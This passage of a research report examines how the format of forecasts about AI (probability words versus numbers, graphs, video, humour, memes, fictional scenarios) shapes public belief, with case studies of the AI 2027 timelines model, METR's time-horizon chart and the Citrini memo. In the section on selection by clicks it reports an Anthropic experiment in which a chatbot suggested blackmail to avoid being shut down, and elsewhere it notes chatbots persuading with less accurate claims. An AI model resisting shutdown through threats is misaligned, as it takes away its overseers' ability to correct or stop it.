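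An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so the volcanologist had not necessarily made a mistake in any version. Two more experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used floods and forest fires. Forecasters who gave a range of 10% to 30% lost no more credibility than those who gave a single figure of 20%, and narrowing the range to 15% to 25% made no clear difference.

These results seem to favour numbers, but they cover only forecasts that look wrong afterwards. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) also tested forecasts that look right. Participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser called a large rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it a low or high percentage chance. Participants then learned that they had acted on the forecast, and whether the stock had risen. They rated the adviser's accuracy,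 how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser in future. The table shows which format earned higher ratings, and by how many SDs.

| Forecast and outcome | First experiment (258 people) | Second experiment (601 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability, stock rose | Numbers, by 0.96 SD | Numbers, by 0.80 SD |
| Low probability, stock fell | Words, by 0.80 SD | Words, by 0.46 SD |
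| High probability, either outcome | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Collins and Mandel argue that "unlikely" sounds like advice against buying, while "a 20% chance" leaves the advice unclear and may even sound encouraging. People give an adviser more credit when clear advice works out and more blame when it does not. At high probabilities, words and numbers suggest the same advice, so the choice between them stops mattering. In the second experiment, the adviser's credibility depended heavily on whether the apparent advice had worked out. Once the researchers allowed for that, the gap between the stated probability and the outcome barely helped predict how credible people found the adviser.

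The words also conveyed the probability inaccurately. Collins and Mandel intended "unlikely" to mean about 25% in that experiment, but participants translated it as 48% on average. They intended "likely" to mean about 75%, but participants translated it as 63%.

Suppose two commentators both give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, but one says "20%" and the other says "unlikely". The one who said "20%" will probably look wiser if AGI arrives by then, and the other will probably look wiser if it doesn't. They made the same forecast, so the difference in reputation would come from format alone, and it would appear only once the outcome was known. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* and an earlier study by the same researchers, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, found no consistent effect of format on credibility before people knew the outcome. Using a percentage therefore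 probably does little to make a forecaster more believable when an AI forecast has not yet come due.

Precision about the outcome may matter more. Jenkins and colleagues cite research in which people trusted precise forecasts more than vague ones, although precise forecasts are less likely to be correct. "AGI in 2028" is less probable than "AGI between 2026 and 2035", but may sound more expert. Adding detail to a scenario has a similar effect.

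### One election forecast, two impressions

Even when forecasts are numerical, the choice of number can change what people learn. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to win 52% of the vote in a two-way race, and her forecasts usually miss by about 2 points. The candidate then has about an 84% chance of winning, which would fall to about 69% if the expected share were 51%. A reader who sees only "84%" could easily imagine a landslide, while one who sees only "52%" could think the candidates had about equal chances.

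Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, tested this with The Economist's forecast of the 2022 French presidential election. In the first week of April, shortly before the vote, they randomly assigned 2,934 people to see no forecast or some combination of three versions. One gave each candidate's expected vote share, one gave the probability of reaching the second round, and one described that probability in words.

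People tended to overestimate candidates' vote shares. Those who saw only the vote shares lowered their estimate for Emmanuel Macron by nearly 5 percentage points, which brought it closer to both the forecast and the result. Those who saw only the probabilities raised it by about as much, so they ended up further from the result than people who had seen no forecast. The probabilities also widened the range of vote shares that people considered plausible for Macron and for Marine Le Pen. The verbal version of the forecast had little effect.

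The probabilities still helped people name the two candidates who would reach the second round when shown alongside vote shares, though neither number alone produced a clear improvement. Both numbers come from the same model, but people cannot work out a candidate's chance of winning from a vote share without its margin of error. So the groups differed partly because they had been given different information, and partly because people made mistakes converting one number into the other.

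Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found a similar confusion in American experiments. According to Barnfield and colleagues' summary, people who saw win probabilities considerably overestimated the leading candidate's vote share, and people who saw vote shares were less confident about who would win.

AI forecasts can also be stated as either a median date or a probability by a given date. In 2025, Lifland forecast a superhuman coder with a median of 2030 and put the chance of one by the end of 2027 at about 20% or more. A headline would make this milestone sound comfortably distant if it gave only the median, and alarmingly close if it gave only the probability. Nobody seems to have tested which version misleads readers more, but the French result suggests that they would do best with both.

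### Do graphs persuade by themselves?

Tal and Wansink (2016) claimed in *Blinded with Science* that even a trivial graph makes a statement more believable. Participants read that a new drug reduced illness, and some also saw a simple bar chart that repeated figures from the text. Of those who saw the chart, 97% believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of those who read only the text. Tal and Wansink argued that this happened because graphs look scientific. If the result held generally, a forecaster could make a predicted date more believable just by plotting it.

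Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tried to reproduce the result in four experiments with 623 people in total. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and was sometimes less so. They also found signs that the chart helped people understand how well the drug worked, though only very slightly. These experiments are more reliable than the original study because they used several larger samples. There is therefore little evidence that simply adding a chart makes an AI forecast more convincing.

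A dense display of facts is a more plausible reason for people to believe a forecast more than they should. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*), Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots changed political opinions most when they packed their arguments with information. The training and prompting methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

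### What admitting uncertainty costs

Forecasters sometimes leave out their doubts for fear that readers will stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. People read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement that the figures were uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as saying that the true figure could be higher or lower. Numerical ranges reduced trust very little, which is consistent with what Jenkins and colleagues found for probabilities.

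Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, found that giving a range can increase trust in scientists. A representative sample of more than 1,000 Americans read a prediction about sea-level rise. Those who saw a best and a worst case along with the most likely figure trusted the scientists more, and were more willing to accept the message, than those who saw only the most likely figure. Adding only the worst case had no benefit. The benefit also disappeared when the scientists gave both cases but acknowledged that storm surges made the full effects impossible to predict.

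This last result should worry forecasters, because the most complete statement earned less trust than the tidier one. A forecaster could gain trust by giving upper and lower limits without mentioning what they leave out. Many AI forecasts involve both kinds of uncertainty, because they give a range of dates that itself depends on guesses about technology that does not exist yet. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* said he was hesitant to add disclaimers because they might lead many readers to think the forecast was useless, when he considered it quite informative. Howe and colleagues' result makes that fear reasonable, though the disclaimers would still have been true.

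A critic of *AI 2027* objected instead that the document already had enough disclaimers but that its appearance contradicted them. In his view, the statistics, footnotes and months of work gave readers reason to take the dates seriously despite the caveats. The experiments on uncertainty cannot settle this, because they used short texts without such elaborate supporting material.

### The *AI 2027* timelines model

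The model behind the *AI 2027* dates is the best AI example of a technical format that may have led people to believe a forecast too much. Its simpler version extended the trend in METR's chart to calculate when AI could do tasks long enough to make it a superhuman coder. In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist, argued that the model's assumptions largely determined its answer.

The main target was an assumption about growth. The model set the first doubling of the task length at about 4.5 months. In 45% of its simulated futures, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then

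4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The model fits an endless series of doublings into less than four years, after which it predicts that AI can do tasks of infinite length. The calculation does not use the starting task length. Someone who reran the code with AI starting at 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones still got a most likely arrival date of mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

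The answer depends instead on the 10%, as the formula shows when the first doubling still takes 4.5 months.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Task length becomes infinite after |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never |
| 5% | 90 months |
| 10% (the published assumption) | 45 months |
| 15% | 30 months |
| 20% | 22.5 months |

The original model treated the 10% shrinkage in doubling time as exactly known. Its forecasters disagreed widely about other things, such as how long a task an AI must handle to count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's threshold was six weeks of human work and Lifland's was ten years. If task length doubled steadily every 4.5 months, their dates would be more than two years apart. With shrinking doubling times they are about eight months apart, so assuming shrinkage hides much of the disagreement. titotal also showed that a different curve fitted the past data about as well but predicted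 that AIs would handle tasks of a few months by 2030, when the first curve had reached infinity.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits that the team's reasoning about growth was underdeveloped but defends the shape of the curve. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite task length, and that steady doubling could not reach this after a finite amount of progress, so improvement must at some point be faster. It also argues that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learned them would improve at all long tasks together.

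The reply also answers the nanosecond test fairly well. The team said that doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting point should also make the first doubling slower, which the test did not do. But the reply does not provide evidence for the 10%. When Lifland later estimated how much easier longer tasks become, without seeing what his answers implied for the curve, he got about 7% for one range of task lengths and 30% for another. Applied throughout, 7% would give infinite task length after 64 months, and 30% after 15 months. He called the estimates weak evidence, though better than most of what was available.

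titotal also found an outright error, in the part of the code that calculated how much AI speeds up its own development. Halfway through a typical run, the code had research going about 3.1 times as fast as it would without AI, when Lifland had meant it to be about 1.9 times. Correcting this alone delayed the median arrival by nine months. After the team had dealt with all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, along with a few smaller ones it had found itself, the simpler model's median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500.

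By the definitions used here, the error was in the forecast's content. Format matters because the formulas and simulations may have made readers less likely to look for such errors. Anyone who accepted the 55% figure believed in odds nearly three times as high as the corrected model supported. titotal thought a casual reader would see the data and graphs and assume the dates were well-founded extrapolations. The AI Futures Project replied that it had described the scenario only as "informed by" trends, war games and expert feedback, and had compared the task to predicting a world war. But the timelines forecast had no equally explicit warning, and the team added its warning about intuitive judgement later.

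The team drew the curve on the website separately from the model, as a simplified illustration in which each doubling became 15% easier. The team later found that a coding error had made the curve rise faster in 2025 than intended. It apologised but argued that the error had made its case look weaker, because new AI systems would have beaten the model's actual predictions by more than they beat the curve.

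Kokotajlo also said that the story's date came from his own earlier and cruder estimate, and that the team used the finished model mostly as a sanity check. One of the forecasters said that the timelines model received perhaps 5% as much effort as the story, and that almost none of the people who reviewed late drafts of the story looked at the model. Readers who assumed that the model had produced the story, or that the story's many reviewers had checked the model, had less reason to believe the date than they thought. Nobody has surveyed how many readers made those assumptions, so the size of any format effect is unknown.

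### METR's chart

METR's chart has reached far more people than the model that extended it. Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, Zhengdong Wang, who called METR's measure "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Witkin adds that people who repost the chart often suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. In April 2026, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* called METR's chart the most famous in AI and suggested it might soon be obsolete.

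*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how researchers calculate the time horizon, METR's name for the task length on its chart. They time skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimate how an AI model's chance of success changes with the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR also publishes a stricter version that uses an 80% success rate.

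In March 2025 the leading public model had a time horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability and about 15 minutes at 80%. A simple formula fits both figures:

chance of success = time horizon / (time horizon + task length)

The table uses this formula to illustrate what different horizons would mean if the curve kept the same shape. Its values are not METR's results.

| Time a person needs | Horizon of 1 hour | Horizon of 2 hours | Horizon of 27 hours |
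|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 89% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% | 96% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 20% | 77% |
| 40 hours | 2% | 5% | 40% |

News coverage often turns the trend into a broader claim. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. That is true only of tasks that the model nearly always fails. In the table, doubling the horizon from one hour to two nearly doubles the success rate on eight-hour tasks, but raises it only from 80% to 89% on 15-minute ones.

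People can also misread a 27-hour horizon as the time an AI system works without help. It is the time a person would need for the task, and the AI may finish much sooner or fail. The figure also doesn't apply to every kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because it is harder to train AI on them.

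Other readers turn the trend into a date for AGI. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's early-2026 update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and said that this suggested a median of three years to AGI. The date also depends on how long a horizon AGI would need, which the chart doesn't show. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, Jurkovic's threshold of six weeks and Lifland's of ten years would give dates almost two years apart, even if both men accepted every point on the chart.

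METR has been more cautious than many people who share its chart. Its original 2025 report said that the faster growth of the previous year might be a one-time boost that would fade. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. A 20-hour horizon estimated from such tasks depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, because few tasks are long enough to test it directly.

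METR then built harder tasks with checkable answers. In November 2026 it reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, and they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

The comparison with 2025 is rough because the tasks have changed, but progress has been faster than the early trend implied. Starting from one hour in March 2025 and doubling every seven months gives about seven hours by November 2026. Readers who dismissed the chart as decoration would have had little reason to expect even that much.

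## Video, humour and memes

Few people will ever open METR's data or the code behind *AI 2027*, but millions have watched a video about one of them or scrolled past a joke. A popular format can change public opinion by reaching more people or by moving each person further. Critics of polished AI forecasts mostly worry about how far each person moves, but the evidence that these formats reach more people is much stronger. The two multiply:

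total change in belief = people reached × average change per person

Suppose 30,000 people read a report that raises their credence in a forecast by an average of 6 percentage points, and 3 million watch a video that raises theirs by an average of 2. The video is a third as persuasive per person, but its total effect on public belief is about 33 times as large. The video distorts belief only if its evidence justifies a rise of less than 2 points.

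### The same content on paper and on screen

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared video with text in two experiments on 7,609 Americans. The 72 clips were 48 professional political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each of three or four messages on different subjects, each participant was randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the important images, or get no message. The video and text versions therefore contained nearly the same information.

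The researchers asked participants whether the event in the clip had really happened, for example whether Senator Bernie Sanders had actually said that public colleges should be free, and whether they agreed with the message. People who watched the video were surer that the event had happened, by 0.26 SD for the advertisements and 0.28 SD for the COVID-19 clips. They agreed with the message only slightly more, by 0.08 and 0.11 SD. Across all the clips, the largest effect of video on agreement was smaller than its smallest effect on belief that the event was real.

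By the rough conversion used earlier, an effect of 0.08 to 0.11 SD would raise a credence of 10% to between 11% and 12%. Even this may overstate the advantage of video, because outside an experiment people read articles, which are usually better written than a transcript, and a good article might close the gap. Reading the transcript changed agreement by 0.07 and 0.14 SD compared with getting no message, so the content had about as large an effect as the switch from text to video.

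Someone who watches a researcher predict AGI by 2030 will therefore be surer that the researcher said so, but hardly surer that the prediction is right. The distinction matters less when the filmed event is itself evidence for the forecast. If a company films its robot clearing a table, viewers will be more convinced than readers that the robot did it, and the robot's ability to clear a table is a reason to expect better robots. Hidden cuts and retakes do the most harm in such films, because viewers rely on the footage as a record. The same is true when safety researchers film a chatbot misbehaving in a test they designed.

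False footage does not always have this advantage. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 people in the United States false claims about the Russian invasion of Ukraine or about flight MH370, which vanished in 2014. Video made the claims about Ukraine more credible than text did, but made no difference for MH370. This may be because people have seen a lot of real footage of the war and none of the flight's last hours. If so, video should add little credibility to invented scenes from 2030, because nobody can mistake them for recordings.

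### Length and content

*Let's Get Reel* (2026), first published in July 2026 as *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations*, tested four versions of one foreign policy message: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a similar long text without images, and the short paragraph that such experiments normally use. The researchers predicted in their preregistration that the video would produce the strongest feelings and the largest changes in policy preferences. Instead, its effects were indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. All three long versions beat the short paragraph on every measure except attentiveness.

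The result suggests that what people learn from a message, or how long they spend with it, matters more than whether they watch or read it. The experiment can't separate those two explanations, because the long versions presumably contained more detail and took more time. A fifth version, padded to full length with irrelevant sentences, would have helped to separate them. Content is the more likely explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with information.

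If a half-hour film about AI changes more minds than a social media post, most of the difference may come from half an hour of reasons and examples. The fair comparison is with a half-hour article, but hardly anyone would read one, and neither experiment accounted for whether people would choose to watch or read. Wittenberg and colleagues admitted only people who could prove that they had watched and heard a test clip, then gave each of them a message to watch or read. They point out that people on social media may stop scrolling for a video more often than for text.

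### The film of *AI 2027*

The best-documented example of reach is the film version of *AI 2027*, which 80,000 Hours released on its channel AI in Context as *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. According to *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025), the team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views and got 8.9 million by December 2025. The table compares the film with the channel's second, about the time Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

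| | *AI 2027* film | Grok film |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |

Messinger credits the first film's success to its story, cinematic look, presenter and opening, among other things. The second film had the same presenter and a similar style, cost slightly more and held its viewers for longer, but got less than a third of the views. It had been out for three months less, though views of both had tailed off. The subject probably explains much of the difference, and may have mattered more than the cinematic look. Messinger notes that a BBC film about *AI 2027* was also an unusual success, and that another YouTuber's video about it did about eight times as well as her average.

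An average of 29% comes to nine or ten minutes per view, but most people may have watched for less. If a fifth of viewers finished the film, for example, the others watched only about 11% of it on average, or three to four minutes. A caveat therefore reaches nearly everyone if it comes in the opening, but only the people who stayed to the end if it comes in the last minute.

None of these figures measures belief. When a reader asked what the films were meant to achieve, Messinger replied that the team had not yet decided what outcome to measure and so did not know how much impact it was having. The team has estimated that an hour of viewing is worth between a three-hundredth and a third as much as an hour spent reading the organisation's website. Of the viewers who rated the *AI 2027* film, 97.3% liked it, but people who stop watching after two minutes seldom leave a rating.

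One critic argued that the film should have told viewers that the forecast depends heavily on its authors' intuitions, that the assumptions in the timelines model largely fix its answer, and that the METR chart behind it has serious problems. The critic also complained that the film implied wide agreement among experts, although 76% of the AI researchers in a 2025 survey thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

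The first two complaints are sound, and the AI Futures Project's later warning and corrections support them. The complaint about METR's chart looks weaker now that AI has progressed faster than the chart's early trend. The survey is stronger evidence against the suggestion that researchers agree than against the forecast itself, since researchers can doubt existing methods and still expect new ones soon. All of these complaints are about content, as this report defines it, and an extra minute on the model's assumptions would have answered most of them without changing the film's style.

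Matt Reardon, another critic whom Messinger mentions, objected mainly that the film did not make an argument. If he is right, viewers who came away surer of the forecast were relying on the film's experts and its story. Relying on the experts' testimony would be reasonable, but believing the whole story more than its central claim would be the conjunction fallacy.

### Counting viewer-minutes

Donors who pay for such films want to compare them, and in 2025 two people proposed a formula for AI safety channels:

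quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

"Audience" is how influential the viewers are, "fidelity" is how well the film conveys an important message, and "alignment" is how close that message is to the one the donor wants, from −1 to 1. They estimated that good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Buying YouTube advertisements would produce about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar. On Messinger's figures, the *AI 2027* film produced about 525 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

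Such estimates are rough. One creator protested that errors in the figures for his short clips had given him a score of 18 instead of 389. He also argued that minutes watched are a poor guide to whether viewers act. A video from a little-known channel urged viewers to email their politicians, and fewer than 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails. He believed that a much more polished film with about 18 times as many views led to far fewer emails.

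A larger gap in the formula is that no term measures whether viewers end up closer to the truth. A film that raises viewers' estimate from 10% to 60% when the evidence justifies 20% scores as well as one that raises it to 20%, unless the donor counts calibration as part of the message. An AI company could reverse the sign of "alignment" and use the same formula to plan its advertising.

### Jokes

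Many people encounter AI forecasts through jokes, and research suggests that humour increases knowledge more than it changes attitudes. *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) pooled 89 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.13 between humour and persuasion, or roughly 0.26 SD. The correlation was 0.23 for knowledge, 0.12 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions. Moderately funny messages were more persuasive than very funny ones. A comedian's routine about AI might therefore teach an audience that some researchers expect superhuman programmers soon, without convincing many of them that this will happen.

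In 2007 the communication researcher Robin Nabi and two colleagues offered a reason why jokes persuade so weakly. In their experiments with comedians' material on social issues, people who found the material funny argued with it less but also discounted it as only a joke. Someone who reads a serious claim that AI will do most office work by 2028 may think of objections. If she laughs at a cartoon with the same premise, she is less likely to look for objections, but also less likely to treat the cartoon as a forecast.

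A joke could become more persuasive over time, because people may forget the source of a claim before the claim itself and so stop discounting it. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. Nabi and her colleagues saw signs of one, but Walter and colleagues looked for it across the literature and did not find it. The fear that people absorb AI forecasts from jokes and later believe them therefore has little support.

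Humour can also make a problem seem smaller. When marketing researchers showed people matched pairs of public service announcements, those who saw the funny version thought the social problem was less important to solve. Campaigners who joke about human extinction may have the same effect, though participants in the study judged importance, not probability.

All these estimates are less precise than they look. In *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, Miczo and Zhao reviewed 47 articles and concluded that most studies had compared a funny item with an unfunny one. Such items usually differ in more than humour, so some of the measured effect may come from differences in the information they contain.

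### Memes

A meme is an image or phrase that people adapt and pass on, usually as a joke. In an Italian field experiment on Instagram with about 350,000 users, political memes got more views, screen time and likes than ordinary informative posts. In a second experiment, with 1,781 people, participants learned about as much from memes as from ordinary posts, but they learned little from either and soon forgot it. The memes had only a mild effect on how people interpreted the news.

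Chang, Chen and colleagues, in *The Meme Is the Message*, studied 239,526 Instagram images from the months before the 2024 American presidential election. Images in meme format got more engagement than others, but AI-generated images did so only if they were also memes. The result is a correlation, and accounts with more active followers may simply post more memes, but it agrees with the Italian experiment.

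On whether people believe memes, the experiments mostly point towards doubt:

- Yeon, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From ‘just jokes’ to ‘biased truth’*, showed 900 people political information with and without memes. The memes were engaging but made the information seem trivial and less credible, even when it was true. Memes that sided with ordinary people against elites gained some credibility.
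- Aglioti Colombini, Bracciale and Quaranta (2026), in *Memes and political misinformation*, gave Italians misleading statements by politicians as memes or as ordinary posts. People judged the politicians' memes no truer than their posts, and were less inclined to believe the same messages from an ordinary user.
- Molina (2025), in *Do people believe in misleading information disseminated via memes?*, found that people believed misleading posts about crime and taxes more when the posts suited their identity. That effect was weaker for memes than for text, because the agreeable memes made people angry.

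A fourth study, *The Effects of Memes on Perceptions and Decision Making* (2025), found more influence. Memes changed people's judgements and decisions, most of all when they were negative and refuted some piece of information. The effect persisted when the researchers added a short explanation of each meme's meaning, and they attributed it to the combination of picture and words. A meme mocking a forecast could therefore influence people more than one supporting it, although nobody seems to have tested memes about AI forecasts.

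*Memes About AI as Sociotechnical Narratives* examined 560 AI memes posted on Imgflip between 2016 and 2025. The four main subjects were AI taking over, generative AI, art, and AI's effects on society. Most of the memes repeated familiar images of AI without challenging them, and the humour tended to simplify disagreements.

A joke about robots taking over seldom has a date or a probability, so it can hardly make anyone overconfident in a particular forecast, but it may affect what people believe before they see one. People who have seen many such jokes will find a takeover easy to imagine, which by Carroll's results could make it seem likelier. They may equally associate it with killer robots in films, and so give a serious forecast too little credence. The experiments on credibility make this second effect somewhat more plausible. A screenshot of METR's curve with a caption contains real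 evidence, but Yeon and colleagues' result suggests that the caption could make people trust that evidence less than they should.

### Selection by clicks

Popular formats can mislead the public even if they don't make any individual viewer more gullible, because they affect which claims people see. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports an example that Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety YouTube channel called Species, gave at an event for content creators. He had made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down, and the video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

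The research was the same under both titles, and the version that spread put its most startling detail first. Spartz did not invent that detail, and a single video cannot prove that the title made the difference. Many more people see a title than watch the video. If 5% of people shown a title click on it, 10 million views require 200 million showings, and in 190 million of those the person sees only the title. Repetition probably increases belief most for claims that people see in passing like this.

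A table of invented figures shows what happens when 100 videos compete for views. Half have good evidence and half have weak evidence. More of the weak ones are startling, as in the earlier example of shared forecasts. A startling video gets 100,000 views and any other gets 10,000.

| | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Videos made | 50 | 50 |
| Videos with startling titles | 10 | 30 |
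| Views of startling videos | 1 million | 3 million |
| Views of other videos | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| All views | 1.4 million | 3.2 million |

Half of the videos about AI forecasts have weak evidence, but that half gets 70% of the views. A viewer who knows that half of the videos have good evidence, and assumes that the ones she sees are typical, will trust them too much. She may still be no more trusting than someone who reads plain reports.

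Selecting which forecasts to publicise can also mislead people when every forecast is equally careful. Suppose 20 research groups independently estimate when AI will be able to run a large company alone. Their estimates follow a bell curve centred on 2035, the best reading of the evidence, with a standard deviation of three years. On average, the earliest of the 20 will be about 1.9 standard deviations before the centre, in 2029. If the earliest date makes the best video, millions of people will hear 2029, even though the forecaster is honest and the video reports the estimate accurately. Companies select in the same way when they film a demonstration 20 times and publish the take that worked.

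Selecting for startling claims helps the public when the claims are well supported, as some are. METR's chart, for example, was startling in 2025 and turned out to be too cautious. Messinger calls repeated testing of titles and thumbnails crucial to the *AI 2027* film's success, but says grabby words such as "dark reign" don't necessarily do better. The harm from selection depends on how strongly drama correlates with weak evidence, which nobody has measured for AI forecasts.

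Experiments that assign people to watch or read something cannot detect this problem, because the researcher has already chosen what they see. Even if *c* and *d* in the equation from the first section were both zero, public belief could still drift towards the most clickable forecasts. To detect this, researchers would have to record which AI forecasts appear in people's feeds and compare their predicted dates and evidence with those of all the forecasts published in the same months.

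## Fictional forecasts that reached mass audiences

Experiments cannot easily reproduce the effect of millions of people following the same imagined disaster in the same week. A few broadcasts, films and essays have had audiences that large, and researchers have measured the response to some of them. The most striking apparent effect, and the hardest to interpret, came in February 2026, when American share prices fell the day after an investment firm published a fictional memo about AI.

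### The Martian panic

On 30 October 1938 CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which told much of its story through fake news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman repeats the traditional account that thousands of Americans packed churches, fled their homes and jammed switchboards.

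The best-known figures come from the psychologist Hadley Cantril, who estimated in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) that 6 million people heard the play. In a poll some weeks after the broadcast, 28% of those who had heard it said they took it for news, and about 70% of that group said it had frightened or disturbed them. Multiplying these figures gives about 1.2 million frightened or disturbed people.

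The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow doubt both the size of the audience and the panic. A ratings service that telephoned about 5,000 households that evening found only 2% listening to Welles, and far more people were listening to a comedy programme on another network. By the time of Cantril's poll, people had read weeks of newspaper stories about a panic, which may have affected their memories. Saying that a programme "disturbed" them also doesn't mean that they ran into the street. The historian A. Brad Schwartz read listeners' letters from the time and found that some people were truly frightened but few fled.

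The frightened listeners had mistaken a play for the news, often because they tuned in late, and some thought the invaders were German. The broadcast is therefore weak evidence that fiction can make people believe a forecast they know is fictional.

### Two disaster films

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, ABC's film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped it would change public opinion, and the Reagan administration worried that it might. Surveys before and after the broadcast mostly found little change in people's views on arms policy or in how likely they thought nuclear war was, though the film made people think more about the subject.

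Weeks of publicity may have moved some people before the first survey, which would hide part of the effect. But one would also expect this result from sensible viewers, because the film showed how terrible a nuclear war would be, which most people already believed, and gave them little evidence about whether one would happen.

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after its release and found that 83% of those who had seen it were worried about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. About one adult in ten had seen it in a cinema, so even if the film caused the whole gap, it would have raised the share of all adults who were worried by only about 1 percentage point.

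The film probably did not cause the whole gap, because people who already worry about the climate may be more likely to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz adjusted for differences such as politics and still found an effect, but could adjust only for what the survey measured. Thomas Lowe and colleagues reduced this problem in Britain by questioning cinema audiences before and after the film, since everyone they questioned had chosen to see it. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change but less inclined to think that it would cause extreme events, perhaps because the film made such events look like something from Hollywood.

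Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied fiction about AI directly in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment on "killer robots" (weapons that choose their own targets). Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons, but this comparison has the same problem as Leiserowitz's. The experimental part reminded some people of science fiction before asking for their views, and the reminder affected mainly those who already watched a lot of it. Both parts measured opposition to the weapons rather than how much people believed a forecast.

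### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on the newsletter site Substack on Sunday 22 February 2026. The firm, which James van Geelen founded in 2023, had built a following by spotting good investments in AI and weight-loss drugs early. Alap Shah, who runs a hedge fund, came up with the idea for the memo.

The memo is about 7,000 words long and is dated 30 June 2028. In its scenario, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Companies have replaced office workers with AI and spent the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less, which pushes other companies to cut costs by replacing workers too. Meanwhile, AI agents that shop for people have no habits or favourite apps, so they find cheaper deliveries than DoorDash offers. They also pay in digital currency to avoid card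 fees of 2% to 3%. Software companies default on their loans, the losses spread to life insurers, and by the end well-paid homeowners are struggling with their mortgages.

Many of the details look like facts. The memo includes invented headlines about real companies, with exact figures, credited to Bloomberg and the Financial Times. In one, the software company ServiceNow cuts 15% of its staff and its shares fall 18%. The preface calls the story a scenario, meant to prepare readers for "left tail risks", investors' jargon for unlikely disasters. It doesn't give a probability. The last lines remind readers that it is still February 2026 and that some of the events will not happen.

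Linas wrote in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a financial technology newsletter, that 16 million people had read the memo on the social network X. That figure is almost certainly a count of views, and X can count a view when a post appears on someone's screen, even if they don't read it.

### What happened to share prices

On Monday 23 February, the S&P 500 fell 1%, the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7%, or 821 points (Choe, 2026, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, Associated Press). The Dow fell further partly because it has only 30 members, weighted by share price, and two of them, IBM and American Express, fell heavily that day.

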